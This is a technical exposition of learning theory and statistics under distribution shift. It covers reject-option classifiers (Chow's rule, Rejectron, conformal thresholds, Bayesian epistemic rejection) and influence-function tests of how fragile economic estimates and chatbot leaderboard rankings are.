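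For example, suppose that a disease raises the level of a substance in the blood. Among people of a given age, the level averages 10 in the ill and 4 in the healthy, in every hospital. If a fraction η of the people of that age are ill, their overall average is 10η + 4(1 − η). Solving for η gives

η = (overall average − 4) / (10 − 4)

An average of 5.2 in one hospital implies η = 0.2, and an average of 7 in another implies η = 0.5. The method requires no diagnoses from the second hospital. Unlike a correction for label shift, it also allows the distribution of ages among the ill to change, because it does the calculation separately for each age.

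The method requires the label to have stable effects. With L possible labels, its main version needs L − 1 measured variables that the label directly influences, each through a mechanism that is the same in all environments. These variables must also respond differently enough to different labels for the equations to be solvable. If the two averages in the example were 4.6 and 4 instead of 10 and 4, an error of 0.3 in the overall average would change the estimate of η by 0.5.

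Goddard and Xiang bound the target error by the method's own estimate of its error, plus terms for estimation error and for how far the assumed invariance fails in the target. Like λ, the last term can't be checked without target labels. A mechanism that has been stable across the training environments may still change in the next one.

In simulations with two labels, the method averaged about 95% accuracy, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network and about 50% for an earlier method based on full invariance. The simulations satisfied the assumptions by design. The coefficients that determined the label were positive in training and zero or negative in the test environment, which is about as hard as possible for a method that doesn't adapt. A version of the method with neural networks also had the highest accuracy at recognising three levels of green light in data from a laboratory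 device that sends coloured light through polarising filters. The causal relations in that device are well understood, and the experiments left the effects of the green light unchanged.

Finding suitable variables is also difficult because the algorithm compares all possible choices, and their number grows exponentially with the number of features. Larger problems therefore need a partial search. Goddard and Xiang also leave open what guarantees hold when the mechanisms are only approximately stable.

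## What theory proves about rejecting inputs

Without target labels, no method that must answer on every input can guarantee a low error rate on an arbitrary target distribution. A classifier that may abstain can do better by rejecting the inputs it is likely to get wrong. It might reject an input because the label is too noisy for any classifier to predict, or because the training data contain too little information about that input. The oldest rejection rule deals only with label noise.

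### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong prediction has loss 1 and a rejection has loss c, whatever the label. Predicting the more probable label at x has expected loss r(x) = min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), the probability that this label is wrong. Choosing the option with the smaller expected loss at every input minimizes the average loss. Chow's rule (1970) therefore rejects x when r(x) > c, or equivalently when η(x) lies strictly between c and 1 − c, and otherwise predicts the more probable label. Its average loss is E[min(r(X), c)]. If c is 1/2 or more, the rule never rejects, because r(x) is never above 1/2.

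In the three-region example, r is 0.05 in region A, 0.4 in B and 0.1 in C. With c = 0.2, Chow's rule rejects only region B, and its average loss is 0.045 + 0.09 × 0.2 + 0.001 = 0.064. The optimal classifier without a reject option has an average loss of 0.082.

### Fixing a cost, a risk or a coverage

Choosing c can be hard, for example when rejecting an input takes up a doctor's time and a mistake harms a patient's health. A user may prefer to set a maximum selective risk and ask for the highest coverage, or to set a minimum coverage and ask for the lowest selective risk. Franc and colleagues proved that these two problems and the original one with c all have a solution of the same form. The system uses the optimal classifier, accepts every input with r(x) below some threshold, rejects every input above it, and accepts inputs exactly at the threshold with some fixed probability.

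This follows from an exchange argument. If a system accepts some inputs with a high r(x) while rejecting equally common inputs with a lower r(x), accepting the second group instead of the first would leave the coverage unchanged and lower the selective risk, so the system is not optimal.

The random choice matters when many inputs share the same r(x). In the example, accepting only regions A and C gives a selective risk of about 5.1%. If the user allows 6%, the best system accepts A, C and a random 28% of the inputs in B, for a coverage of 93.5%. Its threshold is 0.4, far above the permitted 6%, because the many low-risk inputs in A keep the average within the limit even when some inputs from B are accepted. The limit on selective risk applies only to the average over accepted inputs, so a person whose accepted case falls in region B still faces a 40% chance of error.

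The result also holds for a classifier that is not optimal, provided r(x) is that classifier's own conditional error. To meet a target coverage, a system then needs only a score that ranks inputs correctly. One way to get one is to train a second model to predict the first one's loss. Franc and colleagues proved that this method is Fisher consistent, which means it ranks inputs correctly on the whole population. A finite sample, however, may contain no examples of the inputs that matter.

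The share of inputs a classifier must reject to reach a low selective risk depends on the population. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) gives an example with two classes whose measurements are normal with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2. If the classes are equally common, the Bayes error is 15.9%, and getting the selective risk down to 5% means rejecting about 43% of the inputs. The paper also proves that, for two Gaussian classes, the share of rejections needed goes to zero as the target error goes to zero, provided the classes are more than half as far apart as they would have to be to reach the target without rejecting. The example meets that condition for a 5% target, since its means are 2 apart and would need to be about 3.3 apart. The limit is still a poor guide at that error rate, because about 43% of the inputs must be rejected.

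### Using an estimate of η

Chow's rule assumes that η is known. A plug-in version applies the rule to an estimate η̂. At each input it compares three estimated costs: 1 − η̂(x) for predicting 1, η̂(x) for predicting 0, and c for rejecting. None of these is off by more than |η̂(x) − η(x)|, so the option that looks cheapest can exceed the truly cheapest by at most twice that amount. Averaging over the inputs gives

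(cost of the plug-in rule) − (cost of Chow's rule) ≤ 2E|η̂(X) − η(X)|

This is the same bound as for plug-in classifiers that always answer. Any estimate of η that converges on average, including the nearest-neighbour vote under Stone's conditions, therefore gives a rejection rule whose expected loss converges to the lowest possible. Herbei and Wegkamp (2006) proved rates of convergence for plug-in rules with a reject option. The rates depend on how often η(x) comes close to c or 1 − c, where the best decision changes, rather than to 1/2. Ndaoud and colleagues prove that, under a similar margin condition, the plug-in rule for a fixed share of rejections is about as accurate as the rule that knows η. A user who fixes the accuracy instead can control the share of rejections as the sample grows, but that share does not necessarily converge to the smallest possible.

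Rejection requires more accurate probability estimates than classification does. The earlier estimator that shrinks every probability nine-tenths of the way towards 1/2 has no gap as a classifier, but with c = 0.2 it rejects every input, and its average loss is 0.2 instead of 0.064. The hinge loss has a related defect, because its best score shows only which label is more probable. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) proposed a different convex surrogate for classifiers that can reject.

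Abstaining can also let a classifier learn from fewer examples. With noisy labels, the worst-case rate of √(d/n) comes from inputs where η is close to 1/2. A learner that rejects those inputs incurs a loss of c on each, while even the best rule in the family has an expected loss of nearly 1/2 if it has to answer. Kalai and Kanade, in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, cite an algorithm by Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy that achieves fast rates whenever c is bounded away from 1/2, though it may take too long to run. This gain is relative to a rule that always answers. Matching Chow's rule is still hard on inputs where answering and rejecting have nearly equal expected loss.

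### Regions with too little data

The bound for plug-in rules averages the error of η̂ over the source, so it says little about rare inputs. Suppose the sample contains nothing from region C, and the model extends its estimate from region A, so that η̂ = 0.95 in C. The estimated chance of error there is 0.05, well below c, and the plug-in rule confidently predicts 1 where the label is 0 nine times out of ten. On the source this costs 0.072 per input, only 0.008 more than Chow's rule with the true η. After the shift that makes region C half of all inputs, it costs

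0.45 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.50 × 0.9 ≈ 0.48

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of rejection. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model can't recover the relation between input and label, because the labels are noisy or the model family is too simple. Novelty rejection covers inputs very different from the training examples. Many systems handle novelty with a separate filter in front of the classifier. The filter works with any classifier, but it can't use information about where the classifier makes mistakes.

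Bayesian methods can treat both kinds of uncertainty in one calculation. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown parameter θ, and update it with the training data D to get a posterior. The best prediction at x has the lowest expected loss under the posterior. This minimum expected loss is the total uncertainty, T(x, D). If the prior is right, rejecting when T(x, D) > c minimises the expected cost.

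Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, change what the loss is measured against. They charge a prediction only for its regret, meaning its loss minus the loss of the optimal predictor, which knows θ. Given x and D, the expected regret of a prediction is its expected loss under the posterior, minus the expected loss of the optimal predictor. The second quantity is the same whatever the system predicts, so the best answer is still the ordinary Bayesian one. Its expected regret is

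E(x, D) = T(x, D) − A(x, D)

where A(x, D) is the posterior expectation of the optimal predictor's loss, an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty. Rejecting costs a fixed δ, so the rule that minimises expected regret rejects when E(x, D) > δ. For a classifier that pays 1 for each mistake,

E(x, D) = (posterior mean of the highest class probability) − (highest posterior mean class probability)

With two labels, this is the posterior mean of max(η(x), 1 − η(x)), minus max(η̄(x), 1 − η̄(x)), where η̄(x) is the posterior mean of η(x).

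To apply this to region C, we can give η a Beta(a, b) prior there, which has mean a/(a + b). Each label of 1 in the region adds one to a, and each label of 0 adds one to b. Beta(1, 1) makes all values of η equally likely. With this prior and no labels from region C, the mean is 1/2, so the total uncertainty is 1/2. The average of min(η, 1 − η) is 1/4, so half of the total is aleatoric and half is epistemic. With a rejection cost of 0.2, both rules reject.

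| Prior for region C | Labels seen there | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Rule using the total | Rule using the epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Reject | Reject |
| Beta(1,1) | One 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.08 | Reject | Predict 0 |
| Beta(1,1) | Nine 0s, one 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 | Predict 0 | Predict 0 |
| Beta(100,100) | None | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 | Reject | Predict either |
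| Beta(19,1) | None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | Predict 1 | Predict 1 |

If the system rejects both B and C, its average loss is 0.065 per input on the source. After the shift, its loss is about 0.13, compared with 0.48 for the plug-in rule. A system given η would predict 0 in region C and have a loss of about 0.08. Rejection therefore avoids most of the plug-in rule's loss after the shift without requiring the right answer, and it adds almost no loss while region C is rare.

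The two rules differ in region B, where total uncertainty stays near 0.4 however much data arrives, while its epistemic part shrinks to zero. The epistemic rule therefore eventually accepts inputs there, and the classifier is wrong on 40% of them. Accepting them makes sense if rejected cases go to someone who sees the same features, since nobody can beat the optimal classifier with those features, but less sense if a more informative test is available. If the loss is actually 1 for a mistake and 0.2 for a rejection, the total-uncertainty rule has the lower expected loss.

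In a region without data, the result depends entirely on the prior. Beta(100,100) makes it almost certain, before any labels from region C are observed, that the labels there are close to a coin toss. More data would hardly help, so the epistemic rule answers instead of rejecting the input. Beta(19,1) amounts to assuming that new regions resemble region A, and under it the Bayesian rules make exactly the same mistake as the plug-in rule. The Bayesian calculation protects against sparse data only if the prior leaves the label probabilities uncertain in regions without data.

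Franc and Paplham also assume that the model family contains the truth. In the earlier misspecified logistic example, the posterior concentrates on the best-fit parameter as data accumulate, and the epistemic uncertainty goes to zero. The epistemic rule therefore eventually accepts predictions that are wrong on 90% of the inputs.

### A simulation and a dispute about entropy

Franc and Paplham tested the rule on simulated regression problems. In each trial they drew the coefficients of a cubic polynomial from a Gaussian prior and the inputs from a standard normal distribution, then added noise whose variance increased with the input over almost all of its range. They compared rejecting inputs by epistemic uncertainty, by total uncertainty, and by the noise level estimated from a maximum-likelihood fit. For each method they plotted the regret on accepted inputs against coverage, and averaged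 the area under the curve over 3,000 trials per training set size.

The epistemic rule had the lowest area for every amount of data. With little data, the rule that used total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of the uncertainty was epistemic. With more data, most of the uncertainty came from noise, and the total-uncertainty rule's performance became closer to that of a rule that used only noise.

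The experiment shows that the formula works as intended, but the theorem had largely guaranteed this result. The Bayesian rules used the correct noise variance and the same prior that generated the true polynomials, and the score was the regret that the epistemic rule minimises. The experiment did not test a wrong prior or a shift in the inputs. Franc and Paplham leave real tasks for later work, because the posterior of a neural network can only be approximated.

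Many researchers working with Bayesian neural networks measure uncertainty by entropy instead. They define the total uncertainty as the entropy of the average predicted distribution, and the aleatoric part as the average entropy under the posterior. The epistemic part is the difference between them, which equals the mutual information between the label and the parameter. Wimmer and colleagues (2023) proposed axioms that measures of the two kinds of uncertainty should satisfy, and showed that this decomposition violates them. Franc and Paplham reply that the mutual information equals the expected regret under cross-entropy loss, so it is the right quantity for rejection under that loss regardless of the axioms.

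Their reply applies only to the loss it specifies. Suppose that at one input η is either 0.6 or 0.99, with equal probability. The mutual information is about 0.21 bits, but the expected regret in classification errors is zero because the best prediction is 1 in both cases. At another input η is either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability. The mutual information is about 0.03 bits, but the expected regret is 0.1, so the two measures rank these inputs in opposite orders. A system evaluated on wrong labels should use the formula for wrong labels, because mutual information can lead it to select the wrong inputs even when the posterior is exact.

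### Guarantees for any target distribution

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee that needs no prior and no limit on how the inputs shift. The guarantee assumes that a single rule in a family of VC dimension d labels every input correctly on both the source and the target, so there is no noise and η never changes. The learner has n labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs, and the target may contain inputs that the source never produces. The paper's algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

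1. Train a classifier h from the family that makes no mistakes on the source examples.
2. Search the family for a rule g that agrees with h on every source example but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted target inputs as possible. (At first, all inputs are accepted.)
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the target inputs, reject every input on which they disagree, including future ones, and go back to step 2.
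4. Otherwise stop, and use h on all inputs that remain.

The search in step 2 needs only the ordinary training routine. The algorithm builds an artificial dataset in which each source input appears n + 1 times with the label h gives it, and each accepted target input appears once with the opposite label. It then chooses g as the rule with the fewest errors on this dataset. Because of the copies, a single disagreement with h on the source outweighs any number of disagreements on the target.

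Each round removes more than a share ε of the target inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, it accepts and h misclassifies at most a share ε of the target inputs. If that share were larger, step 2 would have found the true rule, or a rule that disagrees with h even more, because the true rule also agrees with h on the source examples. The algorithm never rejects a source example, because g always agrees with h on those examples. By a uniform convergence argument, it therefore rarely rejects new inputs from the source.

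The three-region example, without noise, illustrates the algorithm. Let the label be 1 in A and B and 0 in C, and let the family contain all eight rules. If the source sample contains nothing from C, h may predict 1 there. The rule that differs from h only by predicting 0 in C then agrees with h on the source sample. If half the target inputs come from C, the two rules disagree on half the target, so the algorithm rejects C. If only 1% come from C and ε is 5%, the algorithm accepts C and is wrong on 1% of the target. A single source example from C would make h correct there and prevent the rejection.

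In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier accepts and mislabels at most a share 2ε of future target inputs and rejects at most a share ε of future source inputs, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.10 with 100,000 examples of each kind and 0.03 with a million. The first part of the guarantee limits the share of all target inputs that the classifier accepts and gets wrong. The selective risk, which is the error rate on accepted inputs alone, can be much higher. If the classifier accepts only a tenth of target inputs, and those it accepts and gets wrong make up 5% of all target inputs, half its answers are wrong.

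The second part concerns rejections on the source because no useful limit on target rejections can hold for every shift. If the target has nothing in common with the source, the classifier may have to reject every target input. The rejection rate on the target is at most the rate on the source plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their frequencies. For the shift in the three-region example, this distance is 0.49.

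The unlabelled target inputs are essential. Anyone who finds a single input that h gets wrong can send it repeatedly, and the error rate on the target becomes 100%. A rejection rule fixed in advance can't prevent this, because the input may look ordinary. Rejectron can respond because it chooses what to reject after it sees the target inputs. If one input appears many times, a classifier that disagrees with h on that input disagrees with h on a large share of the target inputs. A similar guarantee therefore holds even if an adversary picks the target inputs with full knowledge of h. However, the system has to collect a batch of inputs before it decides, or revise its decisions later.

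Two lower bounds show how this generality weakens the guarantee. For some families, no method can keep the sum of target errors and source rejections below a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled target inputs, whereas ordinary learning without noise achieves d/n up to logarithmic factors. With noise, where the best rule in the family is wrong on a share ν of both distributions, no method can guarantee a sum below the order of √ν, so 1% noise can mean errors and rejections totalling around 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the method as a substitute for representative data. Their example is a gender classifier trained mostly on photographs of light-skinned people, which would mainly reject photographs of people with darker skin.

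Kalai and Kanade avoid the √(d/n) by returning to a fixed cost c for each rejection. They consider every rule in the family that fits the source labels, and choose the rejections that minimise the cost under the least favourable of these rules. The average cost on the target is then at most

c × (total variation distance) + 2d log₂(3n)/n

which is nearly what a learner would pay if someone told it in advance which target inputs were unlike the source. In the noiseless three-region example, with d = 3, c = 0.2 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.107, nearly all of it from rejecting region C.

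A refinement of the bound replaces the distance with the amount by which the target's frequencies exceed k times the source's, and multiplies the second term by k. With k = 50, that amount is zero, and the bound is about 0.006 for a million source examples. That many examples include enough from region C that the classifier doesn't need to reject inputs there.

A simpler idea is to reject every input whose label the source data do not determine. Even without a shift, this can mean rejecting every unseen input. For example, if each rule in the family predicts 1 on a single input and 0 elsewhere, and the sample contains only 0s, then any unseen input could still be the one labeled 1.

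### Accepting or rejecting the whole test set

Rejectron relies on a routine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any dataset, which is computationally intractable for many simple families of rules. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) set a weaker goal that faster algorithms can meet. Their learner may reject the entire set of target inputs. If it accepts, its classifier must have an error of at most ε on the target, and it must nearly always accept when the target inputs have the same distribution as the source.

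One method compares moments, which are averages of products of up to k coordinates. If any moment of the target inputs differs noticeably from that of the source, the learner rejects the set. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the source labels and predicts with its sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so when the moments match, two polynomials that are close on the source are also close on the target. The method requires the true rule to lie between two polynomials that are nearly equal on average. This holds for linear rules and decision trees, among others, when the source inputs are Gaussian or uniform on strings of bits, depending on the type of rule.

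A more direct method works for linear rules through the origin. The learner uses source data to locate the boundary precisely, then checks that few target inputs fall in the narrow zone where the label is still uncertain.

Certifying a classifier without target labels is sometimes much harder than training one. For monotone rules, whose prediction never changes from 1 to 0 when a coordinate increases, learning on a single distribution takes time roughly exponential in √d, where d here is the number of coordinates. A learner that must also certify its classifier on the target distribution needs time exponential in d.

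A whole-set test can also be too strict. Moment matching may reject a target that differs from the source in much less than a fraction ε of its inputs, if those few are extreme enough to move an average. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) fixes this by removing outliers. The algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the target than on the source. Almost all inputs where the square exceeds a suitable threshold are outliers, so the algorithm can discard them all and lose few ordinary inputs. It repeats this until no such polynomial remains. The resulting learners accept shifts of up to order ε in total variation distance.

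The same procedure can reject individual inputs, with a guarantee like Rejectron's but without its intractable subroutine. For noiseless linear rules and Gaussian source inputs, it runs in time d^(O(log 1/ε)). With noisy labels, the exponent grows like 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 for ε = 0.1 before constants. "Efficient" here therefore refers only to how the running time scales with d, and the algorithm is too slow to run in practice.

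If the source distribution can be anything, rejecting a whole set of inputs is as hard as choosing which inputs to reject, up to a polynomial factor in computing time, even though it looks much easier. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. It was already known that rejecting the whole set is no harder, because given a learner that rejects individual inputs, we can reject the whole set whenever the learner rejects too many of them.

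For the other direction, the new learner runs the whole-set learner on the source and target samples. If the whole-set learner accepts, no inputs need to be rejected. If it rejects, the samples differ, and its decision can be turned into a weak test that tells slightly better than chance whether a single input came from the source or the target. Applying such tests repeatedly divides the input space into three kinds of region. In the first, the whole-set learner accepts and its classifier is reliable. The second contains almost only target inputs, which the new learner rejects. The third contains almost only source inputs, so errors there hardly affect the error rate on the target.

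Because of this equivalence, an efficient whole-set learner for linear rules that needed no assumptions about the source distribution would also solve the decades-old open problem of learning logical formulas that are an "or" of several "and" clauses. So the Gaussian and uniform assumptions in the earlier work were probably unavoidable.

Klivans and colleagues also showed that a learner can avoid this obstacle if, before seeing the target, it can request labels for inputs of its choice. It can then learn linear rules efficiently from any source distribution and reject individual inputs. The learner uses the queries to locate the boundary, accepts inputs that are clearly on one side, then transforms the rest and repeats the process until hardly any source inputs are left. The method requires labels for artificial inputs, which a simulator or chemical assay may be able to provide, but it is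 doubtful that anyone could label images that don't resemble anything.

### Setting a threshold from a finite validation set

Engineers often take a trained classifier with a confidence score and choose a threshold using a validation set of labelled examples held out from training. Suppose the threshold is fixed in advance and the system makes no errors on 300 accepted validation examples. If its selective risk were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^300. That equals 5% when p is about 0.01, so with 95% confidence the selective risk is at most about 1%. With three errors in 300, the upper limit is about 2.6%.

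The calculation works for any classifier and any score, but it assumes that the engineer did not use these 300 examples to pick the threshold. An engineer who tries 20 thresholds on them and keeps one with no errors should divide the 5% chance of a misleading result among the 20, allowing 0.25% for each. This raises the limit to about 2%.

Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues developed, chooses the threshold and provides the guarantee in one step. It gives each of m validation examples a score that is high when the classifier gives the true label a low probability. To allow an error rate of α, it sorts these scores in increasing order and uses the one at position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With m = 99 and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest score. For a new input, it scores every possible label in the same way and lists those with scores at or below the threshold.

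If the new example comes from the same distribution as the validation examples, the score of its true label is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the list contains the true label with probability at least 95%. A system can then answer when the list has exactly one label and abstain otherwise. However, the list can miss the true label on up to 5% of all inputs, and those misses may all fall on inputs the system answers. If it answers on half of the inputs, up to 10% of its answers may be wrong.

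Both guarantees fail under covariate shift, because the validation set is used to estimate an average over the source. In the three-region example, the plug-in rule that accepts A and C has a selective risk of (0.045 + 0.009)/0.91, or about 6%, on the source. After the shift it is (0.0225 + 0.45)/0.95, or about 50%. A larger validation set from the source would not reveal the problem, because the 6% estimate was correct for the source. Region C supplies about 1% of the accepted validation examples but more than half of the accepted target inputs. If the density ratio among accepted inputs can reach 50, a certified selective risk of 1% on the source guarantees only that the risk on the target is at most 50%.

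Importance weighting can correct the average, but by the effective sample size formula, 300 accepted source examples would be equivalent to only about 12 target examples. Even if the classifier made no errors on 12 target examples, the 95% upper limit on its selective risk would be about 22%.

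## What reanalysis of a single dataset shows

Bounds under distribution shift depend on quantities an analyst rarely knows, such as the largest density ratio. But an analyst with only one dataset can still compute how easily its result would change. The standard error doesn't measure this, because it estimates how much the result would vary between samples of the same size from one fixed population. It shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but a larger sample doesn't reduce the error that comes from using the result in a slightly different population.

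### Influence functions

An influence function measures how much a result changes when one value becomes slightly more common. Let T(P) be the result computed from a population P, and replace a small share ε of the population with copies of a value z. The influence of z is the change in T divided by ε, in the limit as ε goes to zero:

IF(z) = lim [T((1 − ε)P + εδ_z) − T(P)] / ε

where δ_z is the distribution that always returns z. Fisher and Kennedy (2019), in *Visually Communicating and Teaching Intuition for Influence Functions*, trace the idea to Hampel (1974), who used it to describe the stability of estimators.

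For a mean μ, the mixture has mean (1 − ε)μ + εz, so IF(z) = z − μ. The influence has no upper limit because z can be as large as we like.

Let m be the median of a distribution with cumulative distribution function F and density f. If a fraction ε of the population moves to a value z above m, the new median m′ satisfies (1 − ε)F(m′) = 1/2, so F(m′) is about 1/2 + ε/2. Since F rises at rate f(m) near the median, m′ is about m + ε/(2f(m)). The influence is therefore 1/(2f(m)) for every z above the median and −1/(2f(m)) for every z below it. If 1% of a standard normal population moves to the value 1,000, the mean rises by 10 and the median by about 0.013.

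### Dropping the most influential points

Dropping one of N data points is a small step in the opposite direction, and it changes the result by about −IF/N. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, use this approximation to find a small set of points that a conclusion depends on. Trying every set is impractical because, with 400 points and a one-second analysis, checking every way to drop four would take over 33 years. Their method has three steps.

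1. Fit the model to all the data and compute each point's influence on the quantity of interest, which might be a coefficient or one end of its confidence interval.
2. Choose a share α of the data to drop, select the points whose removal would move the quantity furthest in the chosen direction, and add up their effects.
3. Fit the model again without those points.

If the refit reverses the conclusion, the analyst has definitely found a set of points that produces the reversal. If it doesn't, another set of the same size might still reverse the conclusion.

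Broderick and colleagues applied the method to several well-known studies in economics. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Study | Result | Original estimate | Points dropped | Estimate after refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon Medicaid | Chance of not being in poor health | 0.099 (0.018) | 219 (0.94%) | −0.030 (0.015) |
| Oregon Medicaid | Days a month without impairment | 1.32 (0.56) | 73 (0.33%) | −0.02 (0.54) |
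| Mexican cash transfers | Consumption of poor households | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 (6.6%) | −2.6 (3.5) |
| Mexican cash transfers | Consumption of their non-poor neighbours | 21.5 (9.4) | 30 (0.70%) | −0.6 (6.8) |
| Mexican microcredit | Household profit | −4.5 (5.9) | 15 (0.09%) | 7.0 (2.5) |

The Oregon study used a lottery for public health insurance to estimate the effect of being insured. For six of its seven health outcomes, dropping less than 1% of the sample reversed the sign of the estimated effect, and for four of them, dropping less than 1% made the reversed effect statistically significant. In a study of cash transfers, the direct effect on poor households was much more robust. But dropping only three households made the effect on their neighbours statistically insignificant, even though the original researchers had already removed the largest consumption values.

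In the Mexican microcredit trial, removing one household out of 16,561 changed the estimate from −4.5 to 0.4 and reduced the standard error from 5.9 to 3.2. That household therefore accounted for about 70% of the estimated variance. The original estimate was not significant, so a change of sign is less surprising here than in the Oregon study. In each of the seven microcredit trials that Broderick and colleagues examined, dropping less than 1% of the data changed either the sign or the significance of the result.

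### Why a small standard error gives no protection

The standard error is about σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the influence values. By the linear approximation, the largest change from dropping a share α of the data is σ times a factor that depends on α and on the shape of the distribution of influence values, but not on N. For α = 1%, this factor is about 0.027 if the distribution is normal, and it can never exceed about 0.1. In the normal case, dropping the worst 1% can therefore move an estimate further than the usual 95% margin of error, 1.96σ/√N, once N exceeds about 5,400.

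For example, suppose a variable is normal with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 1, and we have a million observations. The standard error is 0.001, so the estimated mean is about 20 standard errors above zero. The highest 1% of the values average about 2.7, and dropping them reduces the mean to about −0.007, or seven standard errors below zero. The model is correct and there are no outliers, but the result reverses because the mean is small relative to the spread of the data.

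The method is therefore largely a test of effect size. It is a severe test because it uses the outcomes to choose which points to drop. Covariate shift alone would not remove people this way, since it leaves the relation between inputs and outcomes unchanged. Survey non-response could, if people in poor health were harder to reach. Broderick and colleagues don't recommend discarding results that fail the test, but they would be less confident that such results hold in somewhat different populations.

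### Rankings and classifiers

The same method works for logistic regression, and so for the Bradley–Terry model, which ranks competitors from pairwise contests. The model gives each competitor a score and sets the log-odds that one beats another to the difference between their scores. Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, uses Bradley–Terry to rank them.

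Huang, Shen and colleagues (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, 2025) found that removing 2 of 57,477 votes from a historical Chatbot Arena dataset changed which model ranked first. In those two votes, the second-ranked model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4 and had nearly equal scores, so the reversal shows that the data could barely separate them, not that the whole ranking was unreliable.

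MT-bench uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, and changing its top-ranked model required dropping 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the better questions and judges explain the difference, but MT-bench also compares only six models. In basketball, where scores rather than votes decide the winner, dropping 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team.

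*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) extends the analysis to adding and reversing votes. Reversing a vote is equivalent to dropping it and adding the opposite vote, so the linear approximation of its effect is the sum of those two effects.

Estimating an example's influence is also harder for neural networks, because training twice on the same data can give different classifiers. *f-INE* (2025) uses a hypothesis test that accounts for this randomness. It applies the test to search for mislabelled images in two standard datasets, and to trace a language model's attitude towards a person or topic to the training examples that caused it.

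### When the approximation fails

The approximation can miss a fragile result even in simple linear regression. A point's influence on a slope is proportional to its residual, the distance between the point and the fitted line. But an extreme point can pull the line so close to itself that its residual is almost zero.

Suppose a line through the origin is fitted to 1,000 points where x is 1 or −1 and y = −x, plus one point at x = 1,000, y = 1,000. The fitted slope is 0.998. The linear approximation predicts that dropping the distant point would lower the slope by 0.002, but dropping it actually lowers the slope by about 2, to −1. Refitting without that point would reveal the reversal, but an analyst who refits only when the approximation predicts a reversal would miss it.

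Now suppose there are two points at that distant location. Dropping either one changes the slope by only 0.001, because the other keeps the line almost where it was, which statisticians call masking. Dropping both changes the slope by 2, but adding up the exact effects of dropping each one gives only 0.002.

A greedy method avoids the problem by dropping the most influential point, refitting, and recalculating the influence of the remaining points. In the example, the second distant point's effect becomes obvious once the first is gone. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods for linear regression on simulated and real data, and only the greedy one passed all the tests. It takes longer than the simple approximation because it repeats the calculation after every removal, but it can be far faster than methods based on mathematical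 programming.

Broderick and colleagues report another failure of the approximation, in a complex model that combined the seven microcredit trials. They looked for 177 households whose removal would make the effect of microcredit appear more similar across countries. The approximation predicted that the logarithm of the standard deviation between countries would fall from −2.3 to −4.1. When they refit the model without those households, it rose to −0.15. The standard deviation was already close to zero, where the model's response to changes in the data is strongly nonlinear.

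### Choosing a more stable estimator

An analyst could instead choose an estimator meant to be less sensitive to individual points, such as the median. A single point has bounded influence on the median, but that influence is still large when the density near the median is small. Suppose 501 values are 0 and 500 are 1. Changing one 0 to a 1 moves the median from 0 to 1 but moves the mean by less than 0.001.

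Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026) study how much accuracy an estimator loses when it has to be stable, in *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*. An estimator has worst-case stability β if replacing any one data point, in any dataset, changes the estimate by at most β. Average-case stability also applies to every dataset, but it limits the average change over all choices of the replaced point. An estimator that always returns the same number, such as a classifier that predicts 1 whatever the training data, is perfectly stable in both senses but learns nothing.

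An estimator of the mean of values between −r and r must have a large error on some datasets if it is too stable. The sample mean has worst-case stability 2r/n, since replacing one value changes the total by at most 2r. If an estimator has stability β, replacing all n values one at a time moves it by at most nβ. Its estimates for a dataset where every value is −r and one where every value is r therefore differ by at most nβ. The true means differ by 2r, so its error on one of the two datasets is at least r − nβ/2. If β is far below r/n, the estimator is hardly better than a constant.

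Chakraborty and colleagues call a transition like this sharp. Above a certain threshold, requiring stability causes essentially no loss of accuracy, and below it no useful estimate is possible. In other problems, accuracy declines gradually as the stability requirement tightens. They find that the two kinds of stability allow about the same accuracy for bounded values, but that worst-case stability allows less accuracy than the other kind for heavy-tailed distributions, where extreme values are more common.

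### The nearest population with a different conclusion

Dropping a point changes its weight from 1 to 0. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, allow any reweighting and look for the smallest one that brings a parameter to zero, the point where its sign would change. If P₀ is the original distribution and θ the parameter, then

s = the largest value of exp(−KL(P‖P₀)) over all distributions P with θ(P) = 0

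where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An s-value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough, and an s-value of 0 means that no reweighting will do.
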